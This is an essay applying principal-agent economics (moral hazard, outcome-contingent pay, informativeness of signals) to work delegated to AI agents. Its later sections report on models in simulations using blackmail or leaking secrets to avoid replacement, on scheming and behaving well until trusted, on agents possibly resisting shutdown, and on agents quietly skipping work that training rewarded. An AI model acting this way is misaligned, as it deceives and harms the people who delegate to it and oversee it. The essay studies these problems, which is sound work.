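# Hidden action and moral hazard when work is delegated to AI agents

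## What is hidden action, and why does it matter in delegation?

In economics, hidden action is conduct by an agent that the principal, who delegated the work, cannot observe or cannot prove. The agent acts for the principal, who gains or loses by the result. Employers, banks and car owners are principals, for example, and their employees, borrowers and mechanics are the agents. Moral hazard is the loss that arises because the agent chooses hidden actions to suit itself.

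CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, a unit of an open economics textbook, gives two conditions for a hidden action problem. The action must benefit the principal but require some sacrifice from the agent, and the contract cannot specify it, either because only the agent knows what happened or because no court could verify it. Even an employer who is quite sure that a worker slept all afternoon may have no evidence that would justify docking the worker's pay.

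Hidden action also requires that luck affect the outcome. In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) notes that if the agent's action fully determined the outcome, the principal could work out the action from the outcome. For example, an insurer looking at a claim for a stolen car cannot tell whether the owner left it unlocked or an expert thief broke in.

Arrow separates hidden action from hidden information, where the agent knows something that the principal does not and acts on it. In the case that matters most here, the agent knows it before the contract begins. People buying life insurance often know better than the insurer how likely they are to die young, so if everyone pays the same premium, high-risk people buy more cover and low-risk people buy less. An insurer can respond by offering cheaper cover to customers who accept a larger deductible (the part of a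 loss that the customer bears), so that customers sort themselves by the policy they choose. This helps the insurer learn who is high-risk, but it does much less to control what customers do once the policy is in force, which is the subject here.

### A worked example

Suppose a task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent can work carefully, which costs the agent 10, or carelessly, at no cost. Both parties care only about their average gain, and an agent who turns the job down gets 0.

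| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the result | 80 | 50 |
| Cost to the agent | 10 | 0 |
| Expected value less cost | 70 | 50 |

Care adds 30 to the expected value and costs 10, so it is worthwhile. A principal who can see the agent's effort can pay 10 for careful work and nothing for careless work. This covers the agent's cost and leaves the principal with 80 − 10 = 70. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, calls this kind of arrangement a forcing contract.

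Now hide the effort, and let the principal pay a flat fee w whatever happens. To get careful work the fee has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the job as by refusing it. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by the wanted action as by any other. Here they come to:

- participation: w − 10 ≥ 0
- incentive: w − 10 ≥ w

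Any fee of 10 or more satisfies the participation constraint, but no fee, however large, satisfies the incentive constraint, because w appears on both sides and cancels. Raising the fee therefore gives the agent more money without improving the work. A principal who pays 10 and hopes for care ends up with 50 − 10 = 40 on average instead of 70. A principal who anticipates this will offer almost nothing, get careless work, and keep about 50. In both cases, the 20 that care would have added, net of its cost, is lost.

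The principal also can't be sure from the result whether the agent was careful. Careful work fails 20% of the time, and careless work fails 50% of the time. A principal who initially thinks care and carelessness are equally likely should, after a failure, put the probability of carelessness at 0.25/0.35, or about 71%. After a success, it is still about 38%.

Paying more for success than for failure can get the agent to take care again, but the cost to the principal depends on how much the agent can lose. Limited liability sets a minimum on the agent's pay, often zero, in which case the agent may go unpaid but never owes anything. The principal can then reward success but cannot fine failure, and a reward large enough to make care worthwhile gives the agent, on average, more than the 10 that care costs. The excess is the agency rent, which the agent earns only because the action is hidden.

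### Where the theory came from

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. A householder with fire insurance has less reason to be careful and, in the extreme case, a reason to burn the house down. Arrow brought the idea into economics in a 1963 article on medical care. He wrote that insurance works best when the insured person can't control the insured event, but that in practice the event is never completely outside their control. The cost of treating an illness depends on the patient's choice of doctor and the doctor's willingness to prescribe, as well as on the illness itself. Insurers already used a partial remedy called coinsurance, which requires the patient to pay a share of the bill.

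Insurers also had a checker of sorts in the physician, who certifies that a treatment is necessary. Arrow thought this check was far from perfect. Nobody controlled the physicians, who might order more expensive care for their own convenience or to please their patients. So even this early example of moral hazard included a checker with motives of his own.

Arrow's article asked why the market offered less than complete insurance. Mark Pauly replied in a short comment in 1968 that full coverage may not be optimal. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a page of institutional history from the health-economics centre Penn LDI, credits his comment with launching a field.

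The theory moved from insurance to delegation in general in 1973, when Stephen Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* defined an agency relationship as one in which a party acts for, on behalf of, or as representative of another in some domain of decisions. Ross found elements of agency in essentially all contracts. (The political scientist Barry Mitnick says in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that he independently arrived at a theory of agency, focused on institutions, in the same year.) In Ross's model, the agent does not mind hard work. Both parties care about the action only because it affects the payoff, and they disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ. Ross explained that simply telling the agent what to do would require somebody to monitor whether the agent did it, which may cost more than it is worth even where it is feasible in principle.

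Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, turned to the managers of companies and the shareholders whose money they run. Their premise is that if both parties look after their own interests, there is good reason to think that the agent will not always act in the principal's. They divided the resulting agency costs into three:

- monitoring costs, which the principal incurs to limit the agent's departures from what the principal wants, and which in their usage take in budget limits, operating rules and pay policies as well as inspection;
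- bonding costs, which the agent incurs to guarantee good conduct, or to guarantee compensation if the conduct is bad;
- the residual loss, which is whatever the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones.

In the worked example under flat pay, nobody spends anything on monitoring or bonding, so the agency cost is just the residual loss of 20. If an inspection costing 8 were certain to make the agent careful, the agency cost would fall to 8, and the inspection would be worth buying even though it produces nothing itself. Separating monitoring, bonding and residual loss is useful because it shows that zero misconduct shouldn't be the goal, since past some point further monitoring costs more than the loss it prevents.

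Jensen and Meckling also argue that a firm is a legal fiction that connects many contracts, and that treating it as a person with motives is a mistake. Managers in turn depend on subordinates they cannot fully control, so agency costs arise at every level of an organisation.

Holmstrom gave the problem the form that economists still use. His agent dislikes effort: from pay s and action a the agent gets U(s) − V(a), where V rises with effort. The principal sees only the outcome x, which depends on the action and on chance, and so has to choose a pay schedule s(x). The best schedule for the principal maximises the expected value of what is left after pay, subject to the two constraints from the example, now in general form:

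- participation: E[U(s(x))] − V(a) is at least some minimum H, which the agent could get elsewhere;
- incentive: a is the action that makes E[U(s(x))] − V(a) as large as possible for the agent.

If the principal could observe the agent's action a, the incentive constraint would be unnecessary, because a forcing contract could secure the desired action. Holmstrom proved, under fairly general conditions, that the outcome is strictly worse when the principal cannot observe a and the agent is risk-averse. To motivate effort, the contract has to make the agent's income depend partly on luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. For one set of weights on the two parties' interests, the best contract produces an effort of 1 if the owner can observe it and ½ if the owner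 cannot.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action gains nothing, because pay that depends on the payoff already gives the agent the right incentive. This assumes the agent can bear the loss when things go badly. Under limited liability it cannot, so monitoring becomes valuable again.

Arrow was among those who doubted how much of this describes actual practice. He noted that the relation between patient and physician fits the model almost perfectly, yet physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed the gap partly to the cost of writing and enforcing complicated contracts, and partly to evaluations whose criteria nobody could state in advance, such as a professor's judgement of a student. He also pointed to non-monetary rewards and penalties. Professional training instils a code of ethics, which reputation and formal punishment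 reinforce.

### Handing work to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program trained to process and produce text, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. It works with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The provider is the company that runs the model or the agent and sells access to it. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text that a language model processes, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The trace is the record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and any reasoning it writes out.

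After a model first learns from a large amount of text, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the training reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Sometimes a simple test supplies the score, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Where no such test exists, developers often use a reward model, which is a model that predicts how good an answer is. The training reward resembles a wage, but it changes the model itself instead of paying it.

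A firm might ask an AI agent to list which of its 300 supplier contracts allow the supplier to raise prices without notice. The agent could open every file, or it could open the first fifty and guess the rest from the file names, and the list can look equally finished either way. The firm may discover a wrong entry a year later or never, and even if it does, the error might be an honest misreading of a badly drafted clause.

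Hidden action can still be a problem with AI agents, even though they usually leave a record of their work and human contractors often don't. The provider may show the customer only a summary of the record, and the full record of a long task can run to thousands of lines. Reading it takes the time that the firm meant to save by delegating, so Ross's remark about monitoring that is feasible but not worthwhile applies almost word for word. A customer who does find that the AI agent skipped 250 files may also have trouble proving to the provider, or to a court, that the agreed service included checking them.

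The distinction between hidden information and hidden action also applies to the provider. If the provider knew from its own tests, before the sale, that its model often misses such clauses, the firm faced hidden information. If the provider moved the job to a cheaper model after taking the order, the firm faced hidden action.

The remedies economists have studied for hidden action are pay that depends on results, audits, the threat of dismissal, and liability for harm. Each relies on someone who wants to earn the money, keep the job or stay out of court. In the worked example, that same party bears the cost of 10. When the work is delegated to an AI agent, that party might be a company that saves on computing, or an employee who is supposed to check the output and would rather not. It is far from clear that the trained model itself bears any such cost or has anything to lose. This raises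 the question of which remedies still work when the agent is an AI.

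## How should pay depend on results when effort cannot be seen?

A flat fee of any size does not make the agent careful, so the principal has to pay more for success than for failure. Economists call this outcome-contingent pay. Its cost to the principal depends mainly on how much the agent can lose and how much it dislikes risk.

### A bonus for an agent who cannot pay fines

In the worked example, success is worth 100 to the principal. Care costs the agent 10 and raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose again that the agent is risk-neutral, caring only about its average gain, and that limited liability rules out fines. According to *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020), this set-up goes back to Sappington (1983) and is popular in recent work on contract design.

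Let the principal pay b after a success and nothing after a failure. The incentive constraint is then

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.5b

so b must be at least 10/0.3 = 33.3. Expected pay is 0.8 × 33.3 = 26.7, which gives the agent a rent of 16.7 and leaves the principal with 53.3. That is only 3.3 better than careless work at no pay, which yields 50, and well short of the 70 that the principal could have if effort were visible.

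The rent arises because a careless agent would still succeed half the time, and so would collect 16.7 on average for no effort. Care has to leave the agent with at least as much. More generally, if care costs c and the probability of success is p with care and q without it,

- bonus = c / (p − q)
- rent = q·c / (p − q)

If careless work succeeded only 10% of the time, the bonus would fall to 14.3 and the rent to 1.4. Paying for results costs more when careless work often turns out fine.

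The rent can also lead the principal to give up care that is worth more than it costs. If care cost 12 instead of 10, the bonus would be 40 and expected pay 32, leaving the principal 48. The principal would then prefer careless work at no pay, which leaves 50, even though care adds 30 to the expected value.

Fines would eliminate the rent. If the agent received 16.7 after a success and paid 16.7 after a failure, the difference would still be 33.3, but expected pay would be only 10. The principal could also sell the job to the agent for 70 and let the agent keep the 100 from a success. If the agent had only 5 to lose, the rent would fall only to 11.7.

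### When the agent dislikes risk

Most people would want more than an average of 10 to accept a gamble like that. Suppose an agent has savings of 20 and its utility is twice the square root of its wealth, so each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Suppose also that a guaranteed payment of 10 would just compensate it for taking care. The cheapest contract that satisfies both constraints pays this agent 17.8 after a success and charges it 12.2 after a failure, for an average payment of 11.8.

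The extra 1.8 only compensates the agent for bearing risk. It is not a rent, because the agent is no better off than if it had turned the job down. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that pay has to allocate risk as well as reward work, and that these two purposes conflict when the agent is risk-averse.

Holmstrom derived a condition that the best contract satisfies at each possible result x. For a risk-neutral principal it is

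1/u′(w) = λ + μ · (f_a / f)

where

- w is the agent's pay after result x;
- u′(w) is the utility that one more unit of money would give the agent at that pay, which falls as pay rises, so that a larger left-hand side means higher pay;
- f is the probability of result x when the agent takes the wanted action (or the probability density, if results vary continuously);
- f_a is the change in that probability when the agent works slightly harder;
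- λ is the cost to the principal of giving the agent one more unit of expected utility, and so the price of the participation constraint;
- μ is the price of the incentive constraint, in the same sense.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the principal raises pay after one particular result by a tiny amount. Per unit of the raise, the expected cost is f. The agent's expected utility rises by u′·f, which lets the principal save λ·u′·f elsewhere in the contract. Extra effort also becomes more attractive to the agent by u′·f_a, which is worth μ·u′·f_a to the principal. If the contract is already the best one, a small change cannot improve it, so cost and benefit must be equal:

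f = λ·u′·f + μ·u′·f_a

Dividing both sides by u′·f gives the condition.

The worked example has only two levels of effort, so f_a/f becomes 1 minus the ratio of the result's probability after careless work to its probability after careful work. This is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 for a success and 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 for a failure. For the agent with savings of 20, 1/u′ is the square root of its wealth, and the two constraints fix λ at 5.48 and μ at 1.79. The square root of wealth should then be 6.15 after a success and 2.80 after a failure. Squaring these and subtracting the savings gives the payments of 17.8 and −12.2.

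Under this condition, pay depends on f_a/f, which measures how strongly the result points towards effort or away from it, and not on the result's value to the principal. Suppose that one job in ten brings a windfall worth 1,000 whatever the agent does. The windfall is equally likely after careful and careless work, so f_a/f is zero and the agent should get neither a bonus nor a penalty for it. An ordinary success worth 100 should earn the agent more than the windfall does, because careful work makes that success more likely.

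Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a similar case. If times can be good or bad, the higher of two results may be poor for good times, while the lower may be respectable for bad times. The best contract then pays less for the higher result. Such a contract would be hard to enforce if the agent could destroy or hide part of its output, and economists who want to rule it out often assume that the agent can.

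He also points out that it is odd for the principal to pay as if a failure were evidence of carelessness, because in the model the principal already knows that the contract has made the agent careful. The penalty is there because the agent would not have been careful without the prospect of it.

### What else should affect pay?

The same reasoning applies to other information, such as a supervisor's report or a log of the work. According to the informativeness principle, pay should depend on a signal if, and only if, the signal adds information about the agent's action to what the principal already observes. Holmstrom proved this in 1979. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, studied the best fee schedules with and without imperfect information about the agent's activity. Holmstrom credits him with an independent proof that informative signals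 have value.

Formally, a signal y adds nothing to the result x if their joint probability splits into two factors,

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

with the action a only in the second. Once the principal knows x, the chance of seeing any particular y is then the same whatever the agent did.

For the easier half of the proof, suppose that y adds no information beyond x, and take any contract in which pay depends on both. For each value of x, the principal can replace the pay that varies with y by a fixed sum that gives the agent the same average utility. Every action is worth as much to the agent as before, so its choice does not change. The new contract does not depend on y, and it costs the principal no more than the old one because a risk-averse agent will accept lower average pay in exchange for certainty.

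Now suppose that y does add information, and start from a contract that ignores it. For some result x, some values of y must become relatively more likely when the agent works harder. The principal can raise pay slightly after those values and lower it slightly after the others, keeping the agent's expected utility from the wanted action the same. This strengthens the incentive to work in proportion to the size of the change. The principal can then narrow the gap between pay for good and bad results, which saves on compensation for risk. The extra expected pay needed to compensate for the risk added by using y grows only with the square of the change, so for a small enough change the saving is larger.

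Noise alone therefore never makes a signal worthless. If a supervisor glances at the work once a month and is often wrong, the principal should still give the supervisor's report a little weight. However, the proof assumes that the signal is free, and it doesn't show how much the signal is worth.

In the worked example, suppose that a log of the work comes out clean with probability 0.9 after careful work and 0.3 after careless work, independently of success, and that the agent cannot tamper with it. The best contracts for the two agents are now:

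| Result and log | Probability after careful work | Probability after careless work | Pay to risk-neutral agent, no fines | Pay to risk-averse agent with savings of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, clean log | 0.72 | 0.15 | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| Success, log not clean | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Failure, clean log | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Failure, log not clean | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0 | −10.7 |
| Average pay for careful work | | | 12.6 | 10.1 |

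For the risk-neutral agent, the principal should pay only for a success with a clean log, the combination that most strongly indicates care. The incentive constraint is (0.72 − 0.15)·b ≥ 10, so the bonus b is 17.5. Expected pay falls from 26.7 to 12.6 and the rent from 16.7 to 2.6. Paying for a clean log alone would cost 15 on average, so the log is a better guide to care here than the result, and using both is better than using either alone.

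The risk-averse agent should earn more for a failure with a clean log (10.3) than for a success without one (4.8), because a clean log is stronger evidence of care than a success is. This holds even though the success is worth 100 to the principal and the failure is worth nothing.

If the log came out clean 90% of the time however the agent worked, using it would save the principal nothing. The risk-neutral agent would collect a bonus for success with a clean log less often than one for success alone, so the bonus would have to rise from 33.3 to 37.0, and expected pay would still be 26.7. Tying the risk-averse agent's pay to such a log would add random risk, for which the principal would have to compensate the agent.

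Information about luck can be as useful as information about effort. Holmstrom extends his repairman example to a machine with one component that the repairman cannot influence. If the principal can tell which component failed, the repairman should be paid more when it was the one he cannot influence. Similarly, a farm worker should not lose pay over a crop destroyed by a natural disaster, beyond whatever share of the risk it would be sensible for the worker to bear anyway.

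The accounting rule that people should answer only for what they control therefore needs care. An employee does not control how others perform, but if everyone in the same line of business had a bad year, a bad result is weaker evidence of low effort by that employee. Holmström's lecture defends comparing employees for this reason, but warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. The same reasoning also favours delaying part of the pay when useful information arrives late.

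Insurance gives an example of information to leave out of a contract. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens, but not how much the burglars take. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss adds no evidence about the precautions. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

### How noise weakens incentives

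The general condition can produce strange contracts. James Mirrlees studied the case in which the result equals effort plus normally distributed noise. As results get worse, the ratio of their probability under low effort to their probability under high effort grows without limit, so a very bad result is almost conclusive evidence of low effort. The principal can therefore pay a nearly flat wage and threaten an enormous penalty for results so bad that a hard-working agent almost never produces them. By making the penalty harsher and rarer, the principal can get as close as desired to the outcome that would be possible if effort were visible.

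Nobody writes contracts like this, and Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It assumes that the agent can suffer unlimited losses and chooses only once, before anything happens. But a salesperson with a monthly target can see how the month is going. If the target is already met or out of reach, the salesperson gains by holding further sales back for next month. A fixed commission on every sale removes this incentive, because the next sale earns the salesperson the same amount whatever has happened so far.

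Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom turned this observation into a theorem in 1987. In their model, the agent chooses its effort repeatedly while watching the results come in, and its attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth. The best possible contract is then linear, paying the agent a fixed sum plus a constant share of the total result.

Write the result as x = e + noise, where e is effort and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The agent's pay is αx + β, and effort costs it ½ce². Because the agent is risk-averse, it values this uncertain pay, net of effort, as highly as a certain sum of

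αe + β − ½ce² − ½rα²σ²

where r measures its dislike of risk. The agent chooses e = α/c, so a larger share brings more effort. The fixed sum β only moves money between the parties. The best share therefore maximises what they gain together, e − ½ce² − ½rα²σ². Substituting e = α/c and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

A risk-neutral agent (r = 0) should keep all of any extra result, as if it had bought the job. A risk-averse agent's share should be smaller the more it dislikes risk, the less its effort responds to pay (a higher c), and the noisier the result is as a measure of effort.

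When r = c = 1, the agent would choose e = 1 if effort were visible, and the joint gain would be 0.5.

| | Low noise (σ² = 0.25) | High noise (σ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of the result | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Effort | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Joint gain | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a share of 0.8 in the noisy case, the agent would still supply effort of 0.8, but the risk would cost it 1.28, leaving a joint loss of 0.8. Weak incentives can therefore be a sensible response to poor measurement, but it is better to improve the measurement. If a comparison with similar jobs removed enough shared luck to cut the variance from 4 to 0.25, the best share would rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

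All this assumes that x captures everything the principal cares about. If it doesn't, a strong reward for one measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. But another argument for linear pay doesn't depend on the details of the 1987 model. Holmström cites later work, especially by Gabriel Carroll, in which linear contracts guarantee the principal a minimum payoff when the environment is largely unknown.

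### When an informative signal has no value

The original proof of the informativeness principle uses a shortcut called the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not benefit from a slight change in effort. The full incentive constraint requires comparing the wanted action with every alternative. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, note that the best-known conditions that justify the shortcut are so strong that no standard probability distribution satisfies them.

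Chaigneau and colleagues give the example of an academic who is tempted to stay at home for the day rather than to leave the office a minute early. Similarly, the temptation in the review of 300 supplier contracts is to skip 250 files altogether, since reading each one slightly faster would save little. A signal that can distinguish full effort only from slightly less effort may then be worthless. The researchers therefore require a signal to help distinguish the wanted action from every alternative. Even a signal that does so can be worthless if two kinds of shirking are equally tempting and evidence of one is equally strong evidence that the other did not happen. They prove that almost any small change in the numbers would make such a signal useful again.

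Limited liability is a more serious limit. If the principal in the worked example reads the log only after a failure, this does not reduce expected pay for the risk-neutral agent who cannot pay fines. Pay after a failure is already zero, so a bad log cannot reduce it. A clean log after a failure is weaker evidence of care than success is, so it is not worth paying for either. The bonus stays at 33.3 and expected pay at 26.7. If the principal instead reads the log only after a success, expected pay falls to 12.6, the same as if the principal had read every log.

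For the risk-averse agent with savings of 20, reading the log only after failures cuts expected pay from 11.8 to 10.2, which is nearly all of the possible reduction. The usual practice of investigating failures therefore makes sense when the agent has something to lose, but the principal should investigate successes when the agent has nothing to lose.

*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) proves the general result behind this contrast. When a risk-neutral agent cannot pay fines, a signal has value only if it is informative in the cases where the agent would otherwise be paid, which are the cases that point most strongly to effort. An investigation after failures could still matter if it were conclusive enough. In the worked example, a finding of bad luck would have to be more than four times as likely after careful work as after careless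 work, but the clean log is only three times as likely. The paper also gives an example with a risk-averse agent whose pay after a poor result is already at its minimum, so the problem does not depend on risk neutrality.

More constraints on the contract leave even fewer useful signals. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, consider a manager and investors, neither of whom can lose more than the firm produces. They also require that the investors' payoff never fall when output rises, since otherwise the investors would gain by destroying output, or the manager by adding his own money to it. The best contract is then ordinary debt, under which the manager gets nothing until output covers a fixed repayment and keeps everything above that. A further signal can change only the size of the repayment, and it does so only if it gives information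 about effort once the investors know that output has exceeded the repayment.

A credit rating can meet this test, but evidence that a bankrupt firm's managers misbehaved cannot, because their pay is already zero. The paper mentions that investors noticed Enron's misleading accounts only when the company was already failing.

Even when a signal affects pay, it may do so in an unexpected direction. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2022) find in *How should performance signals affect contracts?* that news of a weak industry should lower the level of output at which a manager starts to earn. News that output has become a more precise measure of effort should lower that level if it was high and raise it if it was low.

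## Who is the agent when the work is done by an AI?

The contracts worked out so far have one principal and one agent. When an AI does the work, several parties usually stand between the person who wants the result and the computation that produces it.

Suppose the firm with 300 supplier contracts buys its review from a legal-software company. That company has built an AI agent on a language model that it pays a provider to run. An employee of the firm is supposed to check the finished list.

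| Party | What others cannot easily see | Who bears the cost of effort | What the party gains by doing otherwise than asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Which model it chose, and how far it tested the AI agent on real contracts | The company, in fees to the provider and staff time | More profit on each review |
| Provider | Which version of the model ran, and how much computing it used | The provider, in computing and engineering | Lower costs or a larger bill, depending on the contract |
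| Model | Whether it read a file or guessed, and what calculation led to the answer | Whoever pays for the computing | No money, though it may repeat behaviour that scored well in training |
| Employee who checks | How many entries they compared with the contracts | The employee, in time and attention | A free afternoon |

A clerk who skips 250 files keeps the time saved, but when a model skips them, any saving goes to a company further up the chain.

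The length of the chain also makes a bad result weaker evidence against any one party. Suppose the list is wrong exactly when at least one of the software company, the provider and the model makes a mistake, and each does so independently one time in ten. The list is then wrong 27% of the time, and when it is, the chance that the provider made a mistake is only 37%. The firm also could not reward or penalize the provider directly, because its contract is with the software company. Any bonus or penalty would have to pass through the software company's contract with the provider.

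AI agents can lengthen the chain by handing parts of a task to other AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether these sub-agents should report only to the AI agent that appointed them or also to the human principal. Under the common law of agency, a human agent can typically appoint a sub-agent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds the rule that a sub-agent may not receive more authority than the AI agent above it received. This rule limits the damage a sub-agent can do, but a sub-agent with very little authority can still skip files.

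### Does the provider fit the theory?

A provider fits the economists' description of an agent fairly well. It pays for computing, so effort costs it money, and it prefers more revenue to less. It can turn customers away or raise its prices, so it has a participation constraint. It also trades under the same name for years and can lose future business over bad work.

A provider's attitude to risk depends on whether its tasks fail independently. If they do, bad luck averages out over millions of tasks, and the provider should need little compensation for accepting pay that depends on results. But if a new version of the model misreads the same clause for every customer, the provider bears all those losses at once.

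How much the provider can lose depends on its wealth and on what its contracts and the courts make it pay. A small software company in the middle of the chain may have almost nothing to lose, like the agent who cannot pay fines.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies the standard theory to an AI agent that secretly chooses which model to use and how hard to work. The paper treats the software as the agent, but its remedy is a payment that rises with the result, and at present such a payment goes to the company that runs the software. The paper is therefore easiest to read as a theory of that company. Jensen and Meckling's warning against treating a firm as a person still applies, because the engineers who decide how much computing a task gets have their own bosses and targets.

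### Does the model fit it?

Each assumption is open to dispute when applied to the model. The model does not pay for the computing it uses, but it can still behave as if it had a reason to limit its effort. This can happen because a training reward that deducts points for long answers will favour stopping early, which looks just like laziness to the customer.

The model also does not receive the customer's payment. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots need not care about money and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Experiments are needed to determine whether a promised payment nevertheless changes what a language model does.

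Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average score, so it treats a guaranteed score of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100 as equally good. This makes it risk-neutral about the score, but it doesn't imply that the trained model is risk-neutral about anything else.

The model has no wealth, so a fine takes nothing from it. Shutting it down or retraining it would be a penalty only if the model tended to avoid either. Models do decline some requests, but largely because developers trained them to, rather than because they have a better offer elsewhere. The minimum expected utility H in Holmstrom's participation constraint has no obvious counterpart here.

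It is also hard to say who would suffer from dismissal. A provider can run thousands of copies of a model at once, stop each when its task is done, and later replace them all with a new version. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* notes that an AI agent, unlike the agent in the usual theory, is not fixed at the moment of delegation. But copying helps the principal, because a test of one copy is evidence about the others. Kolt observes that researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that would not be possible on people.

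Hidden action can still cause a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that an AI agent has no interests of its own, but still identifies two sources of agency costs. The first is a gap in the instructions. For example, an AI agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them without resolving them. The second is a gap in information. For example, the AI agent may rely on a seller's web page that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

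*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) goes further and defines the loss without assuming that the AI agent has intentions or preferences. Suppose that an AI agent recommends products to a user whose personal data it can read. It is misaligned in the paper's sense if

E[price of the recommendation | user is wealthy] > E[price of the recommendation | user is not wealthy]

even though the user never asked for this, or asked for the opposite. Anyone who can compare recommendations across users can test for it.

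The remedies for moral hazard are harder to apply to an AI, because the incentive constraint, and therefore any bonus, is meaningful only if the agent can be better or worse off. But correcting the model's list is useful to the firm whether or not the correction matters to the model.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) tries to measure how far AI agents pursue a payoff. In it, an AI agent reports to a user, who then decides whether to delegate, and the AI agent earns a fee if the user does. The payoff the AI agent misses is exactly the sum of a part due to wrong beliefs about the user and a part due to not acting on its own stated beliefs. Most of the shortfall came from the second part under one experimental procedure, but under another, the AI agent acted in 95% of cases on the values it had stated. Whether a model looks like an economic agent may therefore depend on how the experimenter asks.

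### Is the real problem an incomplete contract?

An employer has to take an employee's dislike of effort largely as given, but a developer can change a model's tendencies by changing the training reward. The provider has most of this control. The software company may be able to train the model further, while the firm at the top of the chain can usually do little more than write instructions.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019) compare the training reward to a contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that, in their argument, the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent should do in every circumstance. People rarely if ever manage to write one, and a reward is incomplete in the same way when it leaves out something its designer cares about.

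This problem would remain even if nothing were hidden. Suppose a supplier's contract lets it raise prices after posting a notice on its website, which nobody at the firm reads. The firm's instructions do not specify whether such a posting counts as notice. A complete trace would show how the AI agent classified the clause, but it would not settle whether the classification was right.

A human lawyer would think about why the firm wanted the list, or would ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and culture supply terms that human contracts leave out, and they want researchers to build AI that can fill the gaps in the same way. Kolt finds that the common law similarly requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask for clarification, though every question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save.

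A model could fill the gaps in its instructions sensibly and still take hidden actions, such as guessing what is in files it was supposed to open. The comparison with contracts also leaves open how anyone could establish that a model fills gaps as intended when nobody is watching.

Economists who study incomplete contracts also ask who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user, the provider of an AI agent, and a platform where the agent operates the user's account. The user and provider invest less in automated access if the platform can block it after they have invested. A protected right to delegate improves their position but leaves some harm to others unaddressed. As a compromise, the paper limits this right to AI agents that meet a verifiable standard of risk.

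### Can incentives work on the model itself?

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents. Incentive pay relies on self-interest, and he sees only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents have any. Giving them self-interest could backfire. He cites Matthew Oliver's argument that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. An AI agent that valued its own freedom might also resist being switched off.

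He is also sceptical of monitoring, because AI agents work fast and on a large scale and may act in ways that people find hard to interpret. People can hardly be expected to supervise in detail a system bought because it outperforms them. Other AI agents could supervise it, but they may fail in the same ways. Enforcement is difficult too, because fines, prison and disgrace have no evident effect on software, and a business that has come to depend on an agent may find it expensive to stop using it.

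Kolt also argues that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, whereas harm from human agents often comes from a lack of motivation. This leaves out the contract review, where the model can read all 300 files but stops at fifty because short runs scored well in training. The model is competent enough, and it need not want anything to stop early. Better incentives for the model would not obviously help, but a better training reward might, and the developer needs a reason to provide one.

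In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more optimistic about the theory. They study systems in which one AI agent divides a task among others and combines their answers. The supervising agent cannot see everything the others have seen, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The supervisor also cannot reliably interpret another model's internal calculations, and it may see only part of that model's written reasoning.

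Honest reports would solve this if all the AI agents had the same aims, but Rauba and colleagues argue that their aims can differ. They cite simulations in which models from several developers sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an aim that conflicts with the principal's. Scheming during the task is a problem of hidden action. If an AI agent instead behaves well until it is trusted and then misuses that trust, the problem is hidden information about what kind of agent it is.

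The distinction depends on when the contract begins, and Rauba and colleagues concede that nobody has defined what a contract with a model is. They suggest treating public release as the start. That works for a provider's safety tests before release, but it fits poorly when one AI agent creates another during a task.

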